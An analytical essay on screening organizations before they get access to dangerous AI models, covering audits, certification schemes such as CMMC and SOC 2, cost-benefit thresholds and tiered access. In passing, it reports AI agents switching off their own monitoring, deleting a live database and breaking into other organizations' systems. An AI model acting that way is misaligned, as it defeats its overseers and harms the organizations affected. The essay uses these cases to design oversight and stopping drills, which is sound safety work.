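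Urgency was a reasonable defence of the 12 June letter, but a much weaker defence of a framework that officials had finished in August and still hadn't published a month later. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know how officials would classify models, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. The same split between public and classified material would work for checks on customers, with the government publishing the standard and keeping secret only the intelligence about a particular applicant. An applicant that failed on secret evidence would still find the decision hard to contest.

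### Allegiance and process quality

Governments use "trusted" for an organization that is on their side and also for one that is competent. The two are different, and the official schemes mix them in different proportions:

| Scheme | Nationality or allegiance | Operational processes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence | Destination, ownership and links of the end user | Mostly the end-use statement, sometimes a visit |
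| Validated End-User status | Organizations in China and India with a record of civil work | Record-keeping, export compliance, on-site reviews |
| Data-centre version | Operators outside arms-embargoed countries, with acceptable customers | Physical security, cybersecurity, control of access, on-site reviews |
| Remote-access rule | Chinese customers of a data centre | None stated, but the operator has to know its customers |
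| Directive of 12 June | Every foreign national | None |
| Permission of 26 June | Listed US organizations and their foreign staff | None published |

A test of allegiance is meant to screen out organizations that would deliberately misuse the model or hand it to a hostile state, however good their routines are. A process test is meant to screen out well-meaning organizations that might leak the model or let an agent act unchecked in a live system. An American company can make either mistake as easily as a foreign one. The group that first got into Mythos Preview did so through one of Anthropic's own vendors, and nothing in the reports suggests that nationality played a part.

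Suppose the hospital network and the medical software firm are both American. One of the network's engineers is a Canadian on a temporary work visa, and everyone at the firm is a US citizen. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the Canadian engineer would have lost access under the directive of 12 June, even though she has a personal login and two supervisors. The firm could have kept using its shared key, and it would have had no way of knowing the nationality of a stranger using the contractor's copy.

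Even a government worried only about foreign powers has a reason to care about process, because it can't enforce a rule about who may use a model unless the organizations with access know who is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls begin with individual accounts, which the hospital network has and the software firm would have to set up.

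A government could also apply the tests one after the other, as BIS tried to do in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule first sorted data-centre companies by nationality. Those headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies could apply for a validated status that covered most of the world, while most others had to apply country by country. All applicants then had to meet detailed security standards. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, so the approach was never tested.

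Telling applicants which test they failed matters more than the order of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has as much expertise in testing these models as almost anyone, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, "because they're American companies". Better security at the institute wouldn't change that. The medical software firm could replace its shared key within a few weeks if someone told it the key was the problem.

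## Do process audits tell safe organizations from unsafe ones?

An auditor could tell the medical software firm about its shared key after a morning on site, which would help the firm. But a developer that uses audits to choose its customers also needs the organizations that pass to be safer than those that fail, by enough to justify the effort of auditing. Research on older kinds of audit suggests that this is achievable when the auditor is independent and measures what actually happens, though a certificate alone is weak evidence of safety.

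### What an auditor would examine

The best-known certificate for managing AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard deals more with how an organization sets its own rules and checks that it follows them than with what those rules should be. The organization writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. The organization also works through a list of controls, justifies any that it leaves out, and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

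The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on four kinds of work, which it calls govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, so a company's claim to follow it is an attestation.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) cover daily work more closely. The Alliance, an industry body, wrote them for auditors who visit organizations that use other companies' AI services. In some steps, the auditor only confirms that a policy exists. In others, the auditor asks for change tickets for new AI features, plans for reversing those changes, and proof that someone reviews the access logs. The auditor also confirms that the people who run the AI don't control its assessment, and that the organization doesn't rely only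 on its provider's audits.

The Cloud Security Alliance's companion document, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), is much less demanding on that last point. Its only step for customers under independent assessments is to review the provider's assessments. A hospital could complete every step in the companion document and still fail the audit.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act imposes legal duties only on deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

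Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Even then, Article 26 probably won't cover the power company's red team, because looking for flaws in a billing system isn't one of the listed uses.

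### Controls on paper and controls in use

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, but it doesn't accept the chart as evidence. An auditor should ask for the reviewer's name, the decisions that person may make, the triggers for an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

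SOC 2 reports, which American accountants designed for companies that handle other people's data, are divided in a similar way. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls are in place and well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the kind Anthropic accepts, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

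Suppose the hospital network promises to close each employee's account within 24 hours of their departure. A Type I auditor reads the rule and checks that the personnel system alerts the IT department to each departure. A Type II auditor takes the list of 120 people who left in the past six months, picks 25 at random, and compares each person's last day with the date their account closed. If the IT department was late with six of the 120, the Type II auditor has about a 76% chance of finding at least one late closure. The Type I auditor would probably find none, because the rule and the alert are both fine.

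The Type II auditor still depends on the company's list of personnel. The contractor who left the software firm with its key on his laptop may never have been in the personnel system, in which case no sample drawn from it could include him. A developer should also read the report rather than just note that the applicant has one, because a company can receive a favourable opinion despite several failures in testing, which the auditor lists in the report.

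### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may pollute heavily must commission a yearly environmental audit. Normally each factory chooses its auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

The researchers left 240 factories under the usual system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

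Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 factories, and at least 52 of those 93 were over the limit. The audit was almost useless for telling clean factories from dirty ones, because a pass lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit from 59% to about 56% at best.

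Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to penalize once it had accurate reports.

This is the best evidence that the same kind of audit can be nearly useless or quite informative depending on who controls the auditor. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Repeat measurements would be harder for AI deployers. An engineer can measure a chimney again the next day, but nobody can check later whether a supervisor read a report before approving it. A second auditor could repeat the parts that leave a record, such as comparing the dates staff left with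 the dates their accounts were closed.

### Accreditation and patients' outcomes

American hospitals need regular inspections to qualify for Medicare, either from a private accreditor they pay, most often the Joint Commission, or from a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using the records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over who were treated for one of 15 common medical conditions or had one of six common types of surgery.

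| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' ratings, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions was one per 250 patients, which did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference in medical readmissions was clearer. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Results were similar whether the Joint Commission or another private body had accredited the hospital.

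The study shows that a more prestigious certificate can add very little. If two AI applicants have both passed a competent audit, a developer has little reason to prefer the one with the more famous auditor. The study can't show what would happen without any inspection, because both groups had passed one.

### Security certificates and breaches

The US government once paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested to "meaningful use", which included analysing security risks. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compared changes in data breaches at hospitals that attested and at matched hospitals that didn't. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but didn't improve further the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by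 insiders.

The early rise in accidents may partly reflect better detection, since a hospital that starts looking for lost records will find more of them. The result for insiders fits the earlier example of the hospital engineer who sells a flaw she was asked to find.

Other researchers measured organizations' networks from outside instead of reviewing paperwork. For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues collected 258 measurements, such as badly configured servers and signs of malicious traffic from the organization's own addresses. They trained a program on some of more than 1,000 reported incidents. In testing, it identified 90% of the organizations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those with no reported incident.

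This supports the third premise of the case for deployer gating, that an outsider can observe an organization's processes before granting access. Careless administration leaves visible signs, and some of them predict incidents. But this evidence comes from ordinary computer networks and from the kind of incidents that become public. An outside scan would not reveal whether the power company's agents can reach its backups.

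### The Pentagon's security certificates

The US Defense Department has gone further than any AI developer in making access depend on audited security, though the access is to contracts. Its scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and the required level depends on how sensitive the contract's information is:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
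|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor itself or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. At Level 2, it can get a conditional pass with a score of 80% if the missing items aren't among the most important, and then has 180 days to fix them.

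Contractors with sensitive information have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2017, but the government mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. A 2019 review by the Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. A 2022 review examined ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Government assessors had examined only 357 organizations when the department published the rule for the present scheme, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The department said in the rule that it had developed CMMC to move away from self-attestation.

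An outside assessor reads the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests some of the controls. Assessors seem to find real gaps this way. MeriTalk reports that 63% of assessed contractors in one survey said they passed on the first attempt. More than a third did not, although nearly all of them had paid for outside help to prepare.

The outside assessments were due to become a condition of many contracts on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended that step, and Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) reports that it suspended the later phases too. In a statement, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. Contractors went back to assessing themselves, with occasional government checks.

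Estimates of those costs vary with what they include. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessors. That figure excludes the cost of meeting the requirements. The Small Business Administration included much more. Its upper estimates, as reported by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), are $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. By these figures, a company that assessed itself would still bear about two-thirds of the cost. CSIS similarly argues that some critics confuse the price of an audit with the price of security that contractors should already have had.

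The shortage of assessors may have been just as serious. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of companies that would need an outside assessment at roughly 80,000. In December 2025, the scheme had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Based on mid-2026 figures in Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, a post on an IT company's blog, each of those assessors would have had about 119 companies left to assess, even if each could work alone. The department could have issued waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers might defeat the scheme's purpose.

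Meanwhile, contractors became less confident in their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 out of a possible 110, which was still far below what their contracts already required.

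The survey took place in May, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November. That expectation may have led them to check their own answers more carefully. If so, the audit had some benefit before it began, and the suspension will have removed part of the incentive to be careful.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September the department had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

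None of this establishes whether certified contractors have fewer breaches. Under the original timetable, researchers could have investigated this by comparing companies that had to get certified early with similar companies whose contracts came up later.

### Why a good certificate can mislead

Defence contractors choose their assessors from an online marketplace, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, so an assessor known for strictness could lose business to a lenient one. The Pentagon tries to prevent this by requiring assessment firms to pass a government assessment at Level 2 themselves. An accreditation body called The Cyber AB also authorizes the firms and enforces a code of conduct. These checks may keep out incompetent firms, but the remaining firms still compete for customers. An AI developer could go further by copying the Gujarat remedy, charging every applicant the same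 fee and assigning the auditors itself. Someone outside the developer should then repeat a sample of the audits, because a developer eager for sales might also prefer lenient auditors.

Two honest assessors can also read the same requirement differently. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon's review that it supports changes to reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations". The scheme lets a contractor appeal, which helps a company that an assessor has failed unfairly but doesn't correct undeserved passes, since no company appeals against one.

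Certificates also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about ten would appear during the life of a three-year certificate. The usual remedy is a lighter check between assessments, such as CMMC's yearly affirmation or the annual visits that keep an ISO certificate valid, though the affirmation is only another attestation. Davies has said that CMMC should rely less on point-in-time assessments.

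Some findings last longer than others, though. Gomez and colleagues, who write about audits inside AI developers, expect assurance about a model's behaviour to fade fastest, assurance about access controls and logging to last longer, and assurance about decision-making authority to last longest. The same is probably true of deployers.

An organization can also prepare for the inspection rather than the danger. The fentanyl manufacturers' surveys had this weakness, because prescribers could give the right answers and ignore them in practice. The Joint Commission tries to prevent this by inspecting hospitals unannounced. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers Medicare patients in 1,984 hospitals. Among those admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the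 weeks before and after.

The gap is small, and adjusting for differences between the patients makes it smaller. But it suggests that staff take more care while inspectors are in the building, and that the effect fades after they leave. An unannounced visit keeps an organization from preparing, but the week of the visit still isn't typical. Records from an ordinary week are better evidence. An auditor of AI deployers could pick past dates, say 3 March and 19 May, and ask for records of everything the agents did on those days.

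The most serious problem for AI may be that an audit covers the wrong systems. A company can get a sound ISO certificate for its head office and run its agents somewhere else. CMMC deals with this by applying its requirements to every system that stores, processes or transmits sensitive data, including subcontractors' systems. One drawback is that large contractors have started demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that don't currently handle any such data.

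When an organization uses AI agents, the audit should cover whatever those agents can reach. An auditor who examined only the test environment at PocketOS might have found nothing wrong, because the credential that let the agent delete the live database was kept elsewhere.

### Stopping an agent

The older security standards were not written for AI agents. NIST wrote the 110 requirements behind CMMC to keep sensitive information confidential, but an agent with valid credentials can destroy a database without revealing its contents.

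NIST's AI framework recommends that an organization have ways to override or switch off an AI system that isn't behaving as intended, and that people know whose job this is, but no auditor has to check. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or something similar, and deployers to put someone competent in charge of oversight. A stop button on one product may not help much if an agent has already started other programs.

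The Cloud Security Alliance has an audit item on security boundaries for agents. The auditor verifies that the organization has a policy on agents and has told its staff about it, trains people before they use agents, and approves each tool based on a risk assessment. The auditor also checks whether the organization monitors agents for unexpected behaviour and gets proper documentation from its suppliers. An organization could meet all of these requirements without ever having stopped an agent.

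Elsewhere in the guidelines, the auditor confirms that the organization regularly attacks its own AI systems to see whether they exceed their authority, and that it acts on the results. This seems to be the closest any of these documents comes to a practical test. It could include a drill in stopping an agent, but doesn't have to.

Such a drill would be simple to run. Suppose the hospital network has 12 agents working on copies of its pump software. At two in the morning, the auditor asks the engineer on duty to stop them all. Eleven stop within four minutes. The twelfth keeps running because it started under an account that isn't on the engineer's list. The auditor then checks whether the log of those minutes is complete, because OpenAI's agents had switched off their own monitoring in October. The network has learned that its list is incomplete, which no policy document would have shown,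 and it can run the drill again after correcting the list.

### Has anyone checked these standards against AI incidents?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI incidents at deployers that meet one of these standards and deployers that don't. Such a comparison would have been difficult so far because the Alliance's current guidelines date from June 2026, the duties in Article 26 don't apply yet, and few deployers report their accidents.

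The developers' own record is not encouraging. Gomez and colleagues noted in December 2025 that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic obtain ISO, SOC 2 and other security certifications. Within eight months, agents from both companies had broken into other organizations' systems. The certificates could still be accurate, because they may not have covered the environments where the agents ran. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered the companies' overall governance. Two companies are also far too few to judge a standard by.

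A proper test of whether certified deployers are safer would need many more deployers than the programmes for the most dangerous models include. Suppose 4% of uncertified deployers have a serious AI accident in a year, compared with 2% of certified ones. A developer would need about 1,140 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Drills would give an answer sooner because organizations fail them more often than they have disasters. If 40% of uncertified deployers failed the stopping drill and 20% of certified ones did, about 80 deployers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The developer would still have to find out whether deployers that fail drills later have more real accidents. It could check this over several years if it kept the drill results and required deployers to report their accidents.

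## Where should the bar be set?

With any audit, a developer will admit some organizations that later cause harm and refuse some that would have been safe. How many of these mistakes the developer can accept depends on the model. A developer might tolerate many with a tool that tidies up code, but very few with a model that can attack a power grid. To set the bar, the developer has to compare the benefits of access with the harm an incident would do.

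Let *b* be the benefit of giving one organization access for a year, *p* the chance that the organization has a serious incident in that year, and *H* the harm that an incident does. Access is worthwhile if

*b* > *pH*.

Both *b* and *H* should include effects on others, such as the hospital network's patients or a bank that somebody attacks with a leaked exploit. These quantities are hard to estimate, partly because estimating them requires moral judgments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

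### A thousand applicants

All the figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 organizations that apply for access to a model, 600 are operationally mature and each have a 1% chance of a serious incident per year. The other 400 are immature and each have a 6% chance. An audit passes 90% of the mature applicants and 30% of the immature ones. Self-attestation passes 98% of the mature applicants and 85% of the immature ones.

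| Policy | Mature admitted | Immature admitted | Expected incidents a year | Harm at which the benefit runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 600 | 400 | 30 | 33*b* |
| Self-attestation | 588 | 340 | 26.3 | 35*b* |
| Audit | 540 | 120 | 12.6 | 52*b* |
| Perfect gate | 600 | 0 | 6 | 100*b* |

The last column is the number of organizations admitted divided by the expected incidents. With no gate, 1,000 organizations gain 1,000*b* in total and cause 30*H* of harm, so the harm cancels the benefit once *H* reaches about 33*b*. Attestation barely improves on this because 37% of the organizations it admits are immature, compared with 40% of those that applied. The audit more than halves the incidents, but it wrongly refuses 60 mature applicants.

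Suppose access is worth $100,000 a year to each organization. If each incident does $4 million of harm, the developer should use the audit, which yields a net benefit of $15.6 million a year, compared with a net loss of $20 million under open access. At $8 million per incident, the audit also produces a net loss, and only a much better gate would make release worthwhile. At $12 million, even a perfect gate produces a net loss, because the 600 mature organizations still have six incidents a year. Deployer gating therefore widens the range of models that a developer can sensibly release, but it can't justify releasing a model so capable that the harm from incidents at mature organizations would outweigh the benefits.

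If an incident costs less than about 20*b*, the audit does more harm than good, because the benefit lost by the organizations it refuses exceeds the cost of the incidents it prevents. At $1 million per incident, open access would be worth $70 million and the audit only $53.4 million.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, ask a similar question about the whole public instead of a pool of applicants. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime harm if anyone could use it online. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. On their assumptions, trusted access would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

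Anterola and colleagues stress that their assumptions are guesses. They assume that trusted access lets through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% of the harm from state hackers, and they leave out the model's benefits to defenders. Nobody has the audited figures on wrongly admitted customers needed to test these percentages. The invented audit leaves 42% of incidents, compared with 1.5% in the estimate for the public, but its applicants are all honest organizations. Most of the reduction in the estimate for the public comes from keeping out ordinary criminals, and an identity check can stop many of them before anyone examines an organization's routines.

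### Testing the assumptions

The 6% is the most doubtful number in the example, since nobody has measured how much more often immature deployers have serious incidents. If their true rate were 2%, open access would remain worthwhile until *H* reached 71*b*, and the audit would raise that limit only to 85*b* while still turning away a third of the applicants. The case for deployer gating therefore depends heavily on the premise that routines make a large difference to the rate of serious incidents.

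Audits also cost money. The audit is most valuable when *H* is about 33*b*, where open access has no net benefit. The audit then produces a net benefit of 240*b*, or 0.24*b* per applicant. If auditing an applicant costs more than that each year, the developer would do better to give access to everyone or to no one, depending on the harm. The Pentagon's figure for a small contractor's first outside assessment is $102,000, or $34,000 a year over three years. At that price, an audit is worth paying for only if access benefits each organization by at least $142,000 a year.

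Many organizations can also fail together. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code in a routine software update reached 18,000 organizations. Suppose the applicants all use one company's login service, and each year there is a 1% chance that intruders take it over and misuse the model through every customer. With the audit in place, this adds 6.6 expected incidents a year and lowers the break-even harm from 52*b* to 34*b*, yet in 99 years out of 100 the developer would see no sign of the danger. Stricter audits of the customers would do little to reduce this risk, though an audit of the login service might help.

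For some models, a single incident could be catastrophic. Even if a perfect gate admitted only mature organizations, each with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one incident among 600 of them would be 99.8% a year (1 − 0.99^600). Admitting only ten would reduce that chance to 9.6%, which is still far too high if the incident is an epidemic. To reduce it to one in 1,000, each of the ten would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

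No auditor could establish a risk that low from a record of past successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests a developer needs before it releases a model, assuming that the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe and that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The developer needs at least 915 tests if the harm would show up in 1% of them, and at least 92,097 if it would show up in 0.01%. The paper is about models, but the arithmetic would be much the same for a laboratory's routines, and no laboratory can rehearse an emergency 92,000 times.

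Finally, organizations change after they gain access. Suppose one in ten of the mature ones becomes immature each year, perhaps because its security chief leaves, and none of the immature ones improves. By the third year, the 660 organizations that passed the audit would have 17.7 expected incidents a year instead of 12.6. The break-even harm would fall to 37*b*, barely above the initial figure for self-attestation.

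### Matching proof to capability

These results suggest asking for more proof as the possible harm rises. If the audit costs a tenth of *b* and attestation costs nothing, open access is best for harms up to about 19*b*, attestation from 19*b* to 27*b*, and the audit from 27*b* to 44*b*. Above 44*b*, the developer needs a better gate or some way to reduce the harm. The table applies this to cyber models. The ranges come from the invented example, and matching them to abilities is a matter of judgement.

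| Harm of an incident | What the model can do | Proof the organization must give | First access | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 19*b* | Review code and patch known flaws | None beyond an ordinary account | Full | None |
| 19*b* to 27*b* | Find and confirm unknown flaws | Verified identity, a signed statement about specific controls, and login rules that the platform enforces | Full, for named staff | New statement each year |
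| 27*b* to 44*b* | Write working exploits | All of that, plus an independent audit of every system its agents can reach | Three months on copies of its systems, with ten users | Yearly audit, and after any major change |
| 44*b* to 100*b* | Attack well-defended systems with little help | All of that, plus a drill in stopping the agents | One project at a time, with the developer watching | Before each project |
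| Over 100*b* | Cause a catastrophe if misused once | No proof is enough | None, though the developer may share finished results | None |

The developer has to decide which row a model belongs in. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends scoring each cyber ability from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state, and rating the model by its highest score. A model that scores 2 on one ability and 5 on another would count as a 5. This is sensible because an attacker will use whatever the model does best.

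Anterola and colleagues propose a more specific trigger for stronger safeguards, which could mark the start of the third row. A model meets this trigger when it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model had done so before 2026, but that spring GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The test has to fix how much computing the model may use, because models get further with more of it. A developer that tested its model with little computing could put it in too low a row.

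### After the first approval

Limited first access reduces the harm an incident can do while the developer knows least about the customer. It also gives an outside evaluator time to test the hospital network's supervisors before they use the model on live systems.

Monitoring may do more good than a stricter audit. If the developer could halve the harm of each incident by noticing it early, the audited model would remain worthwhile until the harm of an undetected incident reached 105*b*. That limit is slightly higher than the one for a perfect gate without monitoring. The developer will rarely know how much its monitoring reduces harm, though planted tests, like the suspicious requests at the vaccine institute, would give it some idea.

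Requiring customers to renew their approval addresses the decline in the audited group. Auditing every customer each year would be expensive, so the developer could audit a random third, along with any customer that has made a major change. Anthropic publishes no expiry date for approval in its cyber programme, although its platform keeps checking whether the rules on logins and keys are met.

When something goes wrong, the developer should be able to suspend access at once, but it should say in advance what will happen next. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This lets it act quickly, but a customer that can't predict the penalty may hesitate to report a problem. An Aspen Digital essay by four Comcast employees calls for thresholds for misuse and consequences that everyone knows beforehand.

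A reasonable scale of penalties would treat concealment as worse than the incident. Suppose someone steals a supervisor's login at the hospital network, and the network reports it within an hour. The developer would block that login and let the other staff keep working. If the medical software firm had access and hid a similar theft for a month, it would lose access entirely and have to reapply as a new customer.

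Appeals are hard to design because a second chance also helps applicants that deserved to fail. Suppose all 340 applicants refused by the audit retook it, and the second auditor made errors independently of the first. Another 54 mature organizations would get in, but so would 84 immature ones. Expected incidents would rise from 12.6 to 18.2, and the break-even harm would fall to 44*b*. Unlimited attempts would eventually admit nearly everyone. Anthropic, which imposes a seven-day wait, recommends reapplying mainly when something has changed or the applicant has better evidence. A developer could require one or the other.

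*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the general choice between accepting a proposal when any one reviewer approves it and accepting it only when several do. An organization should be stricter when wrong acceptances are more common or more harmful than wrong refusals. In the example, requiring two independent audits would cut expected incidents to 7.0 and raise the break-even harm to 74*b*, but it would wrongly refuse 114 mature applicants.

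A second audit has no benefit if both auditors make the same mistakes, as they might if they read the same documents. The fourth level in the table therefore adds a drill instead, which an organization can't pass with convincing paperwork alone.

A good appeal would therefore re-examine only the disputed finding. The developer would tell the applicant which control it failed, and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision would check whether that finding was correct. The explanation also helps applicants that were rightly refused. If 100 of the 280 immature organizations that the audit refused fixed their problems and became mature, about 90 would pass next time. The model would then reach 750 organizations with 13.5 expected incidents, and the break-even harm would rise to 56*b*.

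### How other proposals set the tiers

*Asymmetry by Design* comes closest to this design, since it generally calls for greater organizational maturity as the model becomes more capable. It also prioritizes organizations that many others depend on. In its sample scheme, major operating system developers and security vendors get full access with minimal safeguards, smaller security firms and researchers get partial access, and everyone else gets a model with safeguards against dual-use work.

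An organization's importance affects both sides of the formula. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, it protects over a billion devices, so *b* is very large. But Microsoft is also an attractive target, and an intruder there could do enormous damage, so *H* is large. The proposal acknowledges both effects. Importance is a good reason to spend more on checking an applicant and helping it qualify, but not to remove nearly all the safeguards afterwards.

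The proposal would accept certificates such as ISO 27001 and CMMC as evidence of maturity, along with past incidents, audit results and references from peers. The other evidence should carry more weight than certificates, because a certificate alone may reveal little.

NTI uses four risk levels for biological tools and asks for less proof when the developer hosts the tool. A scientist would need a specific project to download a tool at the highest level, and the developer might confirm the project from grant documents or by contacting a colleague. She would need only a verified identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason for use to access the same tool online. The screening model supports this difference, because a host can monitor and cut off use, which reduces *H*. But these checks establish who the scientist is and why she wants the tool, so they would not detect that everyone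 in her laboratory shares her password.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) relies more on controls that a host can enforce. It sorts biological data into levels and adds protections as the hazard rises. The first level has managed access, audit logs and rate limits, and the second adds accredited identities and hardware keys. At the fourth level, the host screens users in advance and has them work inside a secure research environment with facial recognition. An AI developer could copy this for the top rows of the table, since it would have fewer promises to verify if it controlled the environment.

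Few of these schemes set an explicit upper limit on capability. Toh and Jain do set a level above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules. The screening model supports a narrower conclusion, that some models are too dangerous to give to any outside organization. Those organizations might still benefit from the model's work. In one scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, the developer or a government runs a very capable model itself and carries out security tests for others. The power company would then receive a list of flaws without getting access to the model.

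### Who audits, and who pays

Toh and Jain compare developers, regulators and an independent body as candidates for assigning AI systems to tiers, and the same three could judge organizations. Developers decide quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and to set coarse rules. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that works from published criteria. That body could assign auditors to organizations and check the auditors' work, while the developer kept the power to suspend a customer in an emergency.

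Cloud companies could do part of the job. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues' argument that companies supplying computing power can keep records, verify customers and enforce rules for regulators. A cloud company already knows which accounts a customer has and what the customer's agents can reach there. But it shouldn't have the final say, because it also sells computing to that customer. NTI recommends shared platforms for small developers, because a laboratory with few staff or high turnover may struggle to maintain even simple checks.

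The auditors' fees should come from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Auditing 1,000 applicants at $20,000 each would cost $20 million. If only the 660 successful applicants paid, each would owe about $30,300, and an organization unlikely to pass could apply for free.

Charging every applicant a fee would discourage immature organizations from applying. Suppose access is worth $100,000 and the fee is $40,000. A mature organization with a 90% chance of passing gains $50,000 on average by applying, while an immature one with a 30% chance loses $10,000. But this works only if organizations know how well they are run, and an immature one probably thinks it is run well. A fee would also deter careful organizations whose work mostly protects other people, because they pay the whole fee and receive little of the benefit.

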